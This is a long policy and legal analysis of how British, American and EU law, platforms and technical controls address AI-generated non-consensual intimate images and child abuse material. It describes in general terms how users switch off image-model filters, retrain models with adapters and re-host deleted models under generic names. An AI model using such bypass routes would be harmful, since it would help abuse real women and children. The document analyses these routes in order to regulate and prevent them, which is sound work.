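- The maximum sentence is three years.
- The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the accused made or supplied the thing for this use.
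- The accused has a defence if he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using it to make images without consent.

Consent appears only in that last defence. A developer whose app makes nude pictures of real people therefore has to show what he did to stop customers from uploading photographs of others, even if some customers upload photographs of themselves.

Both offences apply to companies as well as individuals, as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) notes. A director who consents to a company's offence or connives in it is also guilty. British nationals and companies can commit either offence abroad.

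Parliament passed the Act in April 2026, but many of its provisions start only when ministers choose a date. The official text gave this position in late August:

| Provision | Maximum sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse image generators | 5 years | Not in force |
| Running or moderating an online service in order to facilitate child sexual abuse | 10 years | Not in force |
| Generators of intimate images of adults | 3 years | In force since 29 June |
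| Court orders to delete intimate images | 5 years for disobeying an order | Not in force |
| Power to authorise the testing of models | None | In force since 29 June |

Britain thus began punishing suppliers of tools for abusing adults before suppliers of tools for abusing children. Police can already arrest someone for the images, so the delay matters most when they find a purpose-built model on a computer but no pictures, perhaps because the owner has deleted or encrypted them.

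### The power to authorise testing

Testing whether a model can produce CSAM can itself create illegal images, so sections 111 and 112 of the Act let ministers write regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Testers could then examine whether someone has adapted a model to produce CSAM, or whether an ordinary model can produce it. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and withdraw permission.

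The power doesn't authorise anyone by itself, so ministers must make the regulations and approve testers before those testers have any protection. In the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the IWF said the change "could be a vital step" towards making products safe before release.

The list of offences covered by the power includes the one on child abuse generators but not the one on adult generators, though ministers can add offences to it. Prompting a model wouldn't normally fall under the adult offence, but fine-tuning one to see whether its sexual capabilities return might count as adapting it. A tester who keeps the result locked away could probably rely on the "all reasonable steps" defence.

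### What does "made or adapted for use" cover?

The hardest question about both offences is how to tell what a model is for. Courts have probably not settled it yet, so what follows is an interpretation of the text.

A general base model is the easiest kind for a developer to defend. Stable Diffusion can produce abusive images, but its developer made it to produce pictures of all kinds, and "for use" most naturally refers to a purpose rather than to everything a user could do with the model. The government's factsheet says that the child offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. But the factsheet doesn't bind a court, and the Act neither contains the word "optimise" nor requires abuse to be a model's main purpose. The factsheet would give little protection to a developer who knowingly trained a model on abuse images.

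It is much less certain that criminal law reaches a general adult derivative. If its maker trained it to draw sexual pictures of invented adults, it isn't obviously for creating intimate images of any real person. But the definition of a generator also includes things for "facilitating the creation of" such images, and many people combine adult models with face adapters. A court would probably look at the circumstances, and a listing with sample pictures of actresses or instructions for adding a real person's face would count heavily against the maker. Similarly, sexual training captions that refer to childhood could be evidence for the child offence, even if the model appears to be an adult one.

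The law plainly covers a derivative built to make sexual images of one real woman, and its maker is guilty even if he never shares it. A man who trained an adapter on his colleague to generate nude images of her would have committed the offence before he generated any. Someone who only downloads that adapter would not commit this offence, but using it to make an intimate image of her without consent is a separate crime.

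An adapter used to make pornography of a woman could also produce portraits of her in a business suit. A face adapter that a fan makes of an actress for film posters may be technically identical to one that someone else made for pornography. The difference lies in evidence of purpose, such as a file name, a message to a friend or the other models on the computer. A generic file name, like those of the copies on Hugging Face, removes some of that evidence.

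Models of children raise the same difficulty. A model trained on abuse images is clearly a CSA image-generator, while an adapter that a father trains on holiday photographs of his daughter clearly isn't. If a stranger obtains the father's file and pairs it with an adult-content model, the file hasn't changed, so prosecutors might have to argue that he adapted something by combining the two. Once he makes an abusive picture, they no longer need that argument, because the picture is illegal.

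### What American law punishes

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, someone who publishes a digital forgery of an adult can receive up to two years in prison, or up to three for one of a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime. Making one and keeping it is not an offence under the Act, though some states have stricter laws.

Older statutes on child abuse images are far harsher. A first conviction for distributing CSAM carries between five and 20 years in federal prison. Federal law also covers pictures that someone has altered so that an identifiable child appears to be engaged in sexual conduct. Images of children who don't exist are more complicated, because the US Constitution protects some sexual material from government bans. Four Supreme Court decisions set the limits:

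| Decision | What the Court decided |
|---|---|
| *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) | A state can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home |
| *New York v. Ferber* (1982) | Sexual images of real children have no constitutional protection, even if they aren't obscene |
| *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) | A state can punish possession of such images even at home |
| *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) | Congress can't ban sexual images of invented children that aren't obscene |

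A work is legally obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. After the government lost the 2002 case, Congress passed section 1466A, which prohibits obscene images of minors whether or not the child depicted exists.

### The Anderegg case

In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images. He had told the minor that he made them with Stable Diffusion. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home. They allege that he had installed the model on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals and made hundreds of images of young children. Prosecutors accept that they can't link any of the images in the charges to a real child.

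Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and also with transferring such images to a minor under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge. On 25 August 2026, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin upheld that decision. Lee wrote for the court that *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* controlled the case (*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026).

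*United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), available in full from LAW.co, sets out the government's reasons for treating these images like photographs of real abuse. The government argued that offenders could use the images to groom children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, that banning them could shrink the market for real abuse images, and that allowing people to keep them would make it harder to prove that a realistic picture shows a real child. The Supreme Court had rejected each argument in 2002, and the appeals judges considered themselves bound by that decision.

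The 2002 decision left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and child abuse. The appeals judges found that prosecutors had only repeated their old arguments, and the judges' own review of the research was inconclusive. In a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child abuse images had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. That doesn't show that the images caused the conduct, and the Commission had reported in 2012 that most research found no such effect in people without other risk factors.

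In 2002 the Supreme Court reasoned that virtual images indistinguishable from real ones would drive the real ones from the market, since few people would risk prosecution by abusing a child. Generators are now good enough to test this, and hotlines still find photographs of real abuse in enormous numbers, which weakens the Court's argument. Better generators have also strengthened the argument about identification. In a separate opinion, two of the three judges wrote that further guidance from the Supreme Court would help. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also called on the Court to clarify the law.

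The decision covers only obscene pictures of invented children that someone possesses at home, and it does not protect someone who uses a real child's face. Anderegg still faces the other three charges, including production. A person might therefore have a constitutional right to keep a picture but face at least five years in prison for making it. The appeals court didn't have to decide whether that combination makes sense.

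The law also treats receiving a picture from someone else differently. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children, because the Constitution doesn't protect obscenity even when the child is fictional. Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the case in March 2026 (Hall and Carpenter, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). The distinction matters for open-weight models because someone who generates a picture at home doesn't receive it from anybody. Prosecutors argued that Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion over the internet, but the court in his case held that *Stanley* still applied to his possession charge.

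### What police operations have achieved

The best-known operation against AI-generated CSAM is Operation Cumberland, which Danish police led and Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated. It began with a Danish man, arrested in November 2024, who ran a website where people around the world could pay a small sum to see abuse images he had made with AI. In February 2025, Europol announced that police in 19 countries had identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 of them, searched 33 homes and seized 173 devices. Europol also said that a lack of national laws on such images had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

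Police had arrested about 9% of the identified suspects by the time of the announcement, and Europol expected more arrests. The operation worked because one seller's records led to hundreds of customers in many countries, which would have been impossible if each had been making images alone.

Two larger groups of arrests in 2026 followed the same pattern, though they concerned abuse material in general. INTERPOL's *95 arrested in operation targeting distribution of child sexual abuse material* (2026) described action in 17 countries against messaging groups that shared and sold this material. In July, the South China Morning Post's *Norway police says 28 arrested in international child porn operation* (2026) reported arrests in seven countries of men who had paid for access to dark-web forums. Police found the men even though they had used Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays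 whom.

These numbers are tiny compared with the 7,000 or more reports NCMEC received in 2025 of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM. British law-enforcement agencies estimate that up to 840,000 people in the country have a sexual interest in children, though many may never commit an offence.

### Does the threat of punishment deter people?

None of these sources measures whether a new offence reduced the number of abusive images, so the case for deterrence rests on more general evidence. Criminologists usually find that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the length of the sentence. This weakens the case for deterring private generation, where the chance of being caught is probably low. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who make illegal images at home is caught and serves five years. The average punishment across all 1,000 is less than two days in prison.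 Doubling the sentence raises the average to under four days, while catching one in 100 instead raises it to 18.

The rate is invented, and hardly anyone makes this calculation before offending. But the calculation shows why a five-year maximum may do little to deter people on its own. Police learned of Anderegg because Meta reported pictures he allegedly sent through Instagram. Meta would have had nothing to report if he had kept them on his laptop.

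Searching devices can uncover some private collections. Since April 2026, British border officers have been able to make a traveller unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect it holds CSAM. Scanning the device takes about 15 seconds. In a trial with 44 devices whose owners agreed to a search, 70% yielded useful intelligence, and a third of that intelligence concerned child protection. But the scan detects only files already in the police database, so it misses newly generated pictures.

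Many people who make NCII are teenagers who may not think of it as a crime. A boy who digitally undresses a 15-year-old classmate in a photo has made a child abuse image, even if he is 15 himself. A clear law gives schools and parents something definite to warn teenagers about. A prison sentence designed for adults who trade in abuse is a poor response to a teenager's impulsive act, though the classmate may suffer just as much. Under the British generator offences, an offender goes on the sex offenders' register only if the sentence is at least 12 months, which should spare some of the least serious offenders.

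Criminal law reaches a schoolboy who misuses an image model more easily than someone who runs a commercial service from abroad. The boy's victim usually knows who he is, and the local police can go to his home. An anonymous operator abroad can serve British customers from a country with no comparable offence. Britain can prosecute its own nationals wherever they live, but it needs a foreign government's help to prosecute anyone else abroad.

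Some forum users have reportedly moved from sharing images to making them privately as the penalties for sharing have grown. Nobody has established how common this is, and people who stop posting may have stopped making images altogether. If the reports are right, the law has still reduced the harm, because a picture that stays on one computer can't humiliate a woman at work, follow her for years or be copied by other men. But the maker may start sharing again later, and he is harder to catch. A woman who never learns that the picture exists can't report it, so the police are unlikely to hear about it unless they search his computer for some other reason.

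## When are developers and hosting platforms responsible?

Since 2 December 2026, a company in the European Union can break the law by offering an image generator that readily makes sexual pictures of real people, even if it never intended that use. This ban fits finished apps and websites, but it may not cover a developer who publishes only weights. A platform that hosts other people's models usually becomes responsible only after it learns what a particular file is. American law on downloadable models is even less settled.

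### What the EU has banned

The ban adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official wording. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or alter CSAM. The Act prohibits placing either kind of system on the market, putting it into service or using it.

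Read alone, these points would prohibit nearly every capable image model, so Article 5(1a) narrows them. A provider breaks the ban only in one of these situations:

- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- The system's design or abilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

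A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Someone who gets a nude picture by accident is not liable, nor is someone who makes lawful pictures with a badly protected system.

A nudify app is illegal because of its intended purpose. The test of foreseeable outcomes matters more for general image editors. Stan reported that Hugging Face tools undressed a woman on request, and their developers can hardly call that outcome unforeseeable. Showing that the outcome is reproducible would take repeated tests.

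The ban on images of adults does not cover invented people, cartoonish bodies or pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual acts, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law. Some visitors to the AI Forensics test demos wanted degrading pictures of clothed women, and a tool that made only those might be legal.

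The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Jarovsky notes that slightly larger "small mid-cap" companies don't get the lower maximum under this ban. A medium-sized company with a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €2.8 million, while a small mid-cap with a turnover of €60 million could be fined up to €35 million, or 58% of its turnover.

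National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the first day the bans applied, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent nudify apps from spreading. None of these is a model-hosting platform. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the bans apply are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so its interpretation may still change.

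### What counts as an adequate safeguard?

The recitals list measures that a provider could take. Many of them depend on controlling the computer that runs the model.

| Measure | On a hosted service | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Lasts until the operator retrains the model | Lasts until a user retrains the model |
| Training the model to refuse | Lasts until the operator changes the model | A user can undo it |
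| Filters on prompts and pictures | Users can't switch them off | Users can switch them off |
| Usage restrictions | The operator can suspend an account | The developer has only a licence to rely on |
| Detecting abuse | The operator sees every request | The developer sees none |
| Correcting reported misuse | The operator can change the model for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies remain |

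Under the recitals, what a provider must do about reported misuse depends partly on how it released the system, for example through "open-source releases". A developer doesn't have to recall files from other people's computers, because that would be impossible.

Preventive safeguards must meet a stricter standard. They have to both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent abusive output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A developer of downloadable weights could meet the first requirement but not the second. The models that Friedrich and colleagues trained on filtered data still produced a good deal of unsafe output, so careful filtering may not reliably prevent it.

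### Are weights an AI system?

The ban applies to open-source systems too, because Article 2(12) excludes systems covered by Article 5 from the AI Act's open-source exemption. It also excludes systems with marking duties. The exemption spares open-source developers various administrative duties, but it would make little sense for a prohibited practice, since a nudify app harms the person in the picture just as much if its code is open source.

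It is less clear whether a file of weights counts as an AI system at all. The Act distinguishes models from systems, and one of its original recitals explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Article 5's prohibitions apply only to systems. On a plain reading, a developer who uploads only weights hasn't supplied a system.

Under this reading, a developer who packages a model with a simple interface and a safety filter has probably released a system and must show that the filter is adequate. Awkwardly, another developer could publish the same weights with neither and argue that the ban doesn't apply.

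The wording also hints at a wider scope. Article 5(1a) refers to a system's training, architecture and capabilities, most of which come from the model, and the recitals mention open-source releases. During the negotiations, *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, warned that a ban could affect the legality of open-source general-purpose models. In October, by contrast, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) still asked the EU to ensure the rules covered misuse of open-weight models.

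### Applying the test to four releases

A company would probably break the ban if it released a complete image program in the EU that could make realistic nudes of real people and was protected only by a filter that users could switch off. People have removed such filters since 2022, so the company can foresee that users will do so, and changing a setting is hardly a significant technical modification. Under the recitals, providers should plan for this kind of circumvention. The company would be in a much better position if the model rarely produced such pictures even with the filter off.

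If the company trained the model on clean data and tested it, but a stranger later retrains it on sexual pictures, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes the result as a new system for which the person who modified it is liable. Before the law was final, the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch had asked for this outcome. Its policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), argued that whoever removes the protection should be liable, not the provider of the original model.

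Article 5 doesn't state this rule explicitly, but the rule follows if retraining counts as a "significant technical modification", a phrase the Act doesn't define. Under one interpretation, significance depends on how much the model changes, so nearly any retraining that restores a missing ability would count. Under another, it depends on how much work the user has to do, so loading someone else's adapter, which takes seconds, might not count.

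The original developer's liability could depend on whether a "modification" is judged by the user's effort or by the extent of the change. If only effort matters, a base model might become illegal because other people have published convenient adapters for it, even though the developer changed nothing. The extent of the change seems the better test, since "modification" describes what happens to the system. But a court might be less forgiving towards a developer who knew about popular abusive adapters and released a new version that worked with all of them.

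A LoRA adapter made to undress people has an obvious purpose, but it is even harder to call a system than a full set of weights, because it can't generate a picture without a base model. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on a Swedish digital-rights site, Alexandersson (2026) describes anyone who makes such an adapter as the provider of a prohibited system and calls sharing the file illegal. But Alexandersson also says it isn't self-evident that the ban covers the distribution of weights.

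Like the marking duty, the ban may not apply to a hobbyist who shares an adapter outside any commercial activity. A business that runs the same adapter on a website, however, would be offering a complete system with a prohibited purpose. The definitional problem does not arise in British criminal law, because its offences apply to any "thing" made for such use.

The platform that stores the adapter usually isn't its provider under the AI Act, because somebody else made the file and chose to publish it. The platform's responsibility depends mainly on the rules for online hosts.

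### Does the EU ban cover private use?

Published accounts disagree about how the EU ban on AI nudification apps applies to a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home and shows it to nobody. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. Alexandersson goes further and calls generating such a picture on a home computer a direct breach, but adds that national criminal law would usually handle the case.

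The Act's ban on use probably doesn't cover a man who makes a single fake nude for himself. Article 5(1a) prohibits use by a "deployer", and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes someone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity. Article 2(10) repeats the exclusion. A man who sells fake nudes to order can't rely on it, because he is acting professionally.

Supporters of the wider interpretation could argue that sexually abusing another person is never a purely personal matter, especially once the image reaches others. The legislators also described such material as sexual violence, so it would be odd to exclude the people who create it. However, the term they chose is surprising if they meant to include private users.

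Whether the ban covers private use matters most in EU countries that punish only the sharing of fake nudes of adults. If it does, making such a picture is unlawful there even if it is never shared. Either way, a market regulator has no practical way to see what happens on a home computer, so the ban will mainly affect businesses.

### When must a platform act?

The AI Act doesn't change the liability of online hosts (Article 2(5) in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*). Under the main rule, in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host isn't liable for illegal material that a user stores if it doesn't know about the material and promptly removes it or blocks access once it finds out. Governments can't require a host to monitor everything its users upload.

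The new ban gives victims and researchers a stronger basis for complaints. If someone sends Hugging Face a link to a demo that undresses people, with evidence that it works, the company knows that the demo is prohibited by EU law and doesn't only breach its own guidelines. It risks losing its protection if it leaves the demo online. A complaint about an adapter is weaker because the platform can reply that the ban may not cover the file.

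Hugging Face also runs some demos on its own computers. European courts deny the host's exemption from liability to a company whose active role gives it knowledge of, or control over, what users offer. Renting out a processor probably isn't enough by itself to lose the exemption, but promoting a particular demo or helping to build it might be.

Holding platforms liable only for illegal material they know about could discourage them from looking for it. The DSA reduces this problem by letting hosts keep their exemption from liability when they search voluntarily. But a host must still act on any illegal material it finds, whereas it can wait for complaints if it doesn't search. The archivists who uploaded Civitai's deleted models to Hugging Face under generic names made such complaints much less likely.

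Britain's offence of supplying generators of child abuse images has a similar exemption. Once the offence comes into force, a host such as a general storage company won't be guilty for storing a user's file if it had no actual knowledge of what the file was and promptly removed it after finding out. A platform that received a clear report and did nothing would not be exempt.

Australia requires platforms to do more in advance. Its industry standard for "designated internet services", in force since December 2024, treats model distribution platforms as a separate category and requires them to set and enforce rules against the most serious illegal material. The regulator relied on this standard when it intervened at Hugging Face, and the company changed its terms as a result.

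That arrangement lets the regulator influence people it could not easily pursue. An uploader in another country may never have heard of Australian law, but agrees to Hugging Face's terms and can lose an account for breaking them. The regulator only has to supervise one company, but enforcement then depends on how actively that company looks for breaches.

Shultz and colleagues want the EU to impose wider duties on companies that help abusive services operate. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them, 46 of whom were women. Manipulated images of eight members were online at the time. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudify app beside the politician's biography or portrait.

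The larger figure includes search results whose content was gone or may never have existed, so it doesn't mean that fake nudes of 50 politicians were in circulation. But waiting for complaints about images has a weakness, because the gateway pages advertise the means of abuse before anyone has made a picture. Shultz and colleagues propose requiring hosts, payment companies, app stores and domain registrars to check whom they serve, and making companies liable for failing to prevent abuse. They argue that the EU's strongest duties now apply only to the largest platforms, while most of this material is on small sites, often outside Europe.

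### Section 230 and product liability in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Civitai would probably raise this defence immediately if a victim sued it for hosting a user's adapter. Unlike the European rule, the defence usually applies even if the platform knew about the file. It doesn't block federal prosecutions, so a platform can still be prosecuted for knowingly distributing CSAM.

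Section 230's protection ends when a company helps to create the unlawful content. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied a website immunity for writing questions that required users to state preferences that housing law restricts. A company whose model generates a fake nude on the company's servers contributes far more to the picture than a website that displays a user's photograph. Many lawyers therefore doubt that Section 230 covers generated images, though the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question.

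Suing over a product's design is another way around the defence. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents argued that a Snapchat feature displaying a user's speed had encouraged dangerous driving before a fatal crash. The Ninth Circuit allowed the case to continue because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, not as the publisher of anyone's message.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida applied product liability to AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, letting claims about a chatbot app's design proceed. The case concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. That same month, the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexual images of her that she said Grok had made, arguing that Grok wasn't a reasonably safe product.

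All these companies controlled the service in question. Someone who sued the developer of a downloaded model would face further obstacles:

- A court might decide that a free file of weights isn't a product.
- The developer could argue that the user changed the product by adding an adapter or removing a filter.
- A deliberate crime by the user may break the legal link between the design and the injury, unless the crime was foreseeable.
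- Product liability has traditionally dealt with physical injury and property damage, while the harm from NCII is often humiliation or fear.

The victim's best argument against most of these obstacles is that the harm was foreseeable, because the record of abuse since 2022 is public. The last obstacle may be the hardest to overcome, though a victim with a diagnosed psychiatric injury would have a stronger case than one who can show only distress.

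Minnesota has tried to avoid these difficulties with a specific law. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic pictures that add an intimate body part to an original photograph of an identifiable person. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the penalty is $500,000 per violation. Twenty violations could cost $10 million, which few small developers could pay.

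The law took effect on 1 August 2026, five days after xAI challenged it. A federal judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on 2 October while the case continues.

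The appeals court's order is temporary, so the law may survive. AI Challenge Watch lists only free-speech arguments against it, namely that it restricts speech because of its content and prohibits too much. A ruling on those points might not address Section 230. It is also uncertain whether someone who publishes weights "allows" a stranger to make a picture with them months later on a private computer, since the wording fits a website operator much better.

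MPR News reports that xAI has begun suing users it accuses of evading Grok's safeguards to make sexual images. A hosted service can use its account records to find such users, but the developer of an open-weight model usually has no such records.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The person must still prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, although courts can presume some of these when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

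The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an image program for free would normally not be liable under it. But a company that builds the volunteer's program into a paid photo editor can be liable for a defect in that program, because the company has put a commercial product on the market.

A business that gives away weights to attract customers to its hosted service is harder to classify, because the release is free but serves a commercial purpose. Many open-weight licences forbid certain uses, so the model may not count as open-source software. The directive's recitals also treat source code on its own as information, not a product, and a court could take the same view of weights alone.

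The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, and damage to property and data. A woman who developed depression after a fake nude spread at work might qualify, while one who suffered only humiliation would need a different claim, such as one based on privacy. The manufacturer doesn't escape liability just because another person's act contributed to the damage. But a business that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can take the manufacturer's place, which would often protect the developer of the original model.

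Models already on the market, including Stable Diffusion 1.x, remain under the old rules.

### Should developers pay for what users do?

The case for making developers liable starts with foreseeability. In 2022, a developer might have underestimated how many people would train models on real women, but given the counts from Civitai, developers no longer have that excuse. Some precautions also cost little compared with training a model. A developer can filter the training data without making the model's images worse, and can test whether brief fine-tuning restores the model's ability to make sexual images before releasing the weights.

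American negligence law offers a simple way to compare cost and benefit. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Since most safeguards prevent only some abuse, the useful comparison is between their cost and the harm they would avert.

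A safeguard can be worth requiring even if it fails nine times out of ten. Suppose, with invented figures, that people would use a new model to make fake nudes of 2,000 victims, and a court would value the harm at €5,000 each, or €10 million in total. Filtering the training data would cost €300,000 and prevent a tenth of the abuse, or €1 million of harm. A developer who skipped it would save money at the victims' expense.

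Developers reply that the user commits the abuse, often after deliberately removing a protection. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann accept much of this argument, since no developer can prevent every misuse. They would hold developers responsible for failing to take adequate precautions, not for each picture that a determined user makes. This division seems fair, because the user and the developer can be at fault for different things. It still leaves a victim without compensation when someone who is anonymous or has no money misuses a careful developer's model.

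Many developers point to licences that forbid non-consensual intimate imagery, but they can't enforce these against people who use the models in private. It would be more useful to judge developers by what they control before release: the training data, the tests and the decision to publish.

A more serious objection is that liability would burden small and academic developers. A large company can hire lawyers and insure itself, while a university group might stop publishing. Köver reports the concern that excessive liability would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. Even a well-designed rule causes some of this harm until people know what "reasonable and adequate" means.

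European law already caps fines for small companies and requires only safeguards that are reasonable for the system in question. Article 2(6) of the AI Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, though a university that offers its model to the general public may struggle to use that exemption. Lawmakers could impose heavy duties mainly on the few organisations that train popular base models. Most known abusive derivatives come from a few model families, so such a rule could cover those families without burdening most small developers.

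The last objection is Alexandersson's warning that users may turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad, which could bring new risks. In the example above, suppose that four in five of the people whom the filter stopped used another model instead. The filter would then avert only €200,000 of harm at a cost of €300,000, and requiring it would no longer look worthwhile.

But each developer could make the same excuse by pointing to the others. As more developers filter, fewer good alternatives remain, so each filter prevents more harm. Foreign developers also want European customers and rely on the same few platforms to distribute their models, so some of them can still be pressured to filter. This argument is weaker for older models, because people can keep using them whatever the next developer does.

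## How do the layers work together, and what do they cost?

Several controls outside the model prevent more abuse than one, but less than expected from their separate success rates, because they tend to stop the same people. A teenager who relies on a website faces nearly every control, while someone who runs a model at home and shares the pictures in a private group avoids most of them.

### When two controls stop the same people

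Suppose that each of two controls stops 60% of attempts to make or share an abusive image. If they fail independently, 16% of attempts get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If both stop exactly the same attempts, the second control adds nothing and 40% get through. The general rule is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails)

The last term is the chance that the second control fails on an attempt that has got past the first. It is probably well above 40% here, because someone who can run a model at home can avoid both a service's filter and a platform's upload rules.

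In an invented example, 60 of 100 attempts come from people who rely on a ready-made service, 30 from people willing to install software and download a derivative, and 10 from organised groups that make and trade their own derivatives. Each control stops 90% of attempts by service users, 20% of those by downloaders and none of those by organised groups, or 60% of all attempts.

| Who makes the attempts | No controls | One control | Two controls | Three controls |
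|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service users | 60 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Downloaders | 30 | 24 | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| Organised groups | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total that get through | 100 | 40 | 29.8 | 25.4 |

Three independent controls would leave 6.4 attempts, a quarter of the number in the table. The third control achieves little because hardly any service users remain for it to stop. At that point, a control that stopped half the downloaders would prevent more attempts than another filter.

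A service can also refuse most abusive requests and still fail to stop most people who keep trying. If it refuses 90% of abusive requests and someone tries ten times, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, assuming that each try is independent. If the service suspends an account after three refusals, the chance falls to 27%. The suspension complements the filter by limiting repeated attempts, which the filter can't do.

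American lawmakers have mostly added layers of the same kind. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) identified 11 kinds of technology that support intimate deepfake abuse, from training datasets to payment processors. Only five of the 63 state laws they read on such deepfakes explicitly target technology companies. Most of the others target individuals who make, request or share the images, so another such law adds little against someone the police can't identify.

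### How people with no skill borrow it

The three groups in the example interact. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a 4chan board where people post a photograph and ask others to make a sexual image from it. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected 3,661 threads and identified 15,902 AI-generated sexual images and 8,203 videos. A few skilled users produced much of this material, and the most active made 780 items, or about 19 a day.

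Someone who requests an image on the board needs no model, graphics card or account with a hosted service. One skilled volunteer can therefore help many others bypass several controls. The person asking still has to find the board, make the request in public and wait for a volunteer.

Private individuals accounted for 55.8% of the targets. That majority is somewhat uncertain because the software that separated celebrities from other people was right on only 88 of 100 test images. But requests for pictures of private individuals outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one, which also suggests that most targets were private individuals.

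The board also helps people who want to generate images themselves. Cui and colleagues found links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, 98.7% of them on a single archive. Hugging Face or Civitai had deleted 63% of the models on that archive at least once, yet all were still available to download. Closing the archive would break nearly all of those links, but it would not remove copies that people had already saved.

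Hardware requirements, as well as policy, create some friction. According to Cui and colleagues, an image model such as SDXL needs a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, while the video model Wan 2.1 needs 24, which many people don't have. This barrier will probably shrink as hardware improves and programmers make the models more efficient.

### What happens when a supplier disappears?

Two events in spring 2025 might have reduced the sharing of sexual deepfakes. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and a week later one of the largest sites for them closed after a company it depended on withdrew its service. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what happened on three other forums.

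The study used synthetic control to estimate how active each forum's deepfake section would have been without the two events. For each forum, the estimate came from a weighted mixture of the sections for ordinary pornography, chosen so that its past activity best matched that of the deepfake section.

Activity rose. Over the following 23 weeks, the 4chan request board averaged 3,294 more posts a week than the estimate. A second forum had 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week, and the AI section of a third had 103 more posts and 11 more contributors. Two other sections of the third forum showed no significant change.

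Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users moved elsewhere. That is plausible, but the rapid improvement of AI image and video tools in 2025 weakens the comparison. It would have increased activity in deepfake sections, but not in ordinary pornography sections, even if the large site had stayed open. On the second forum, the rise began in March, before either event. The 4chan result is the least certain statistically, since chance would produce one as extreme about one time in ten.

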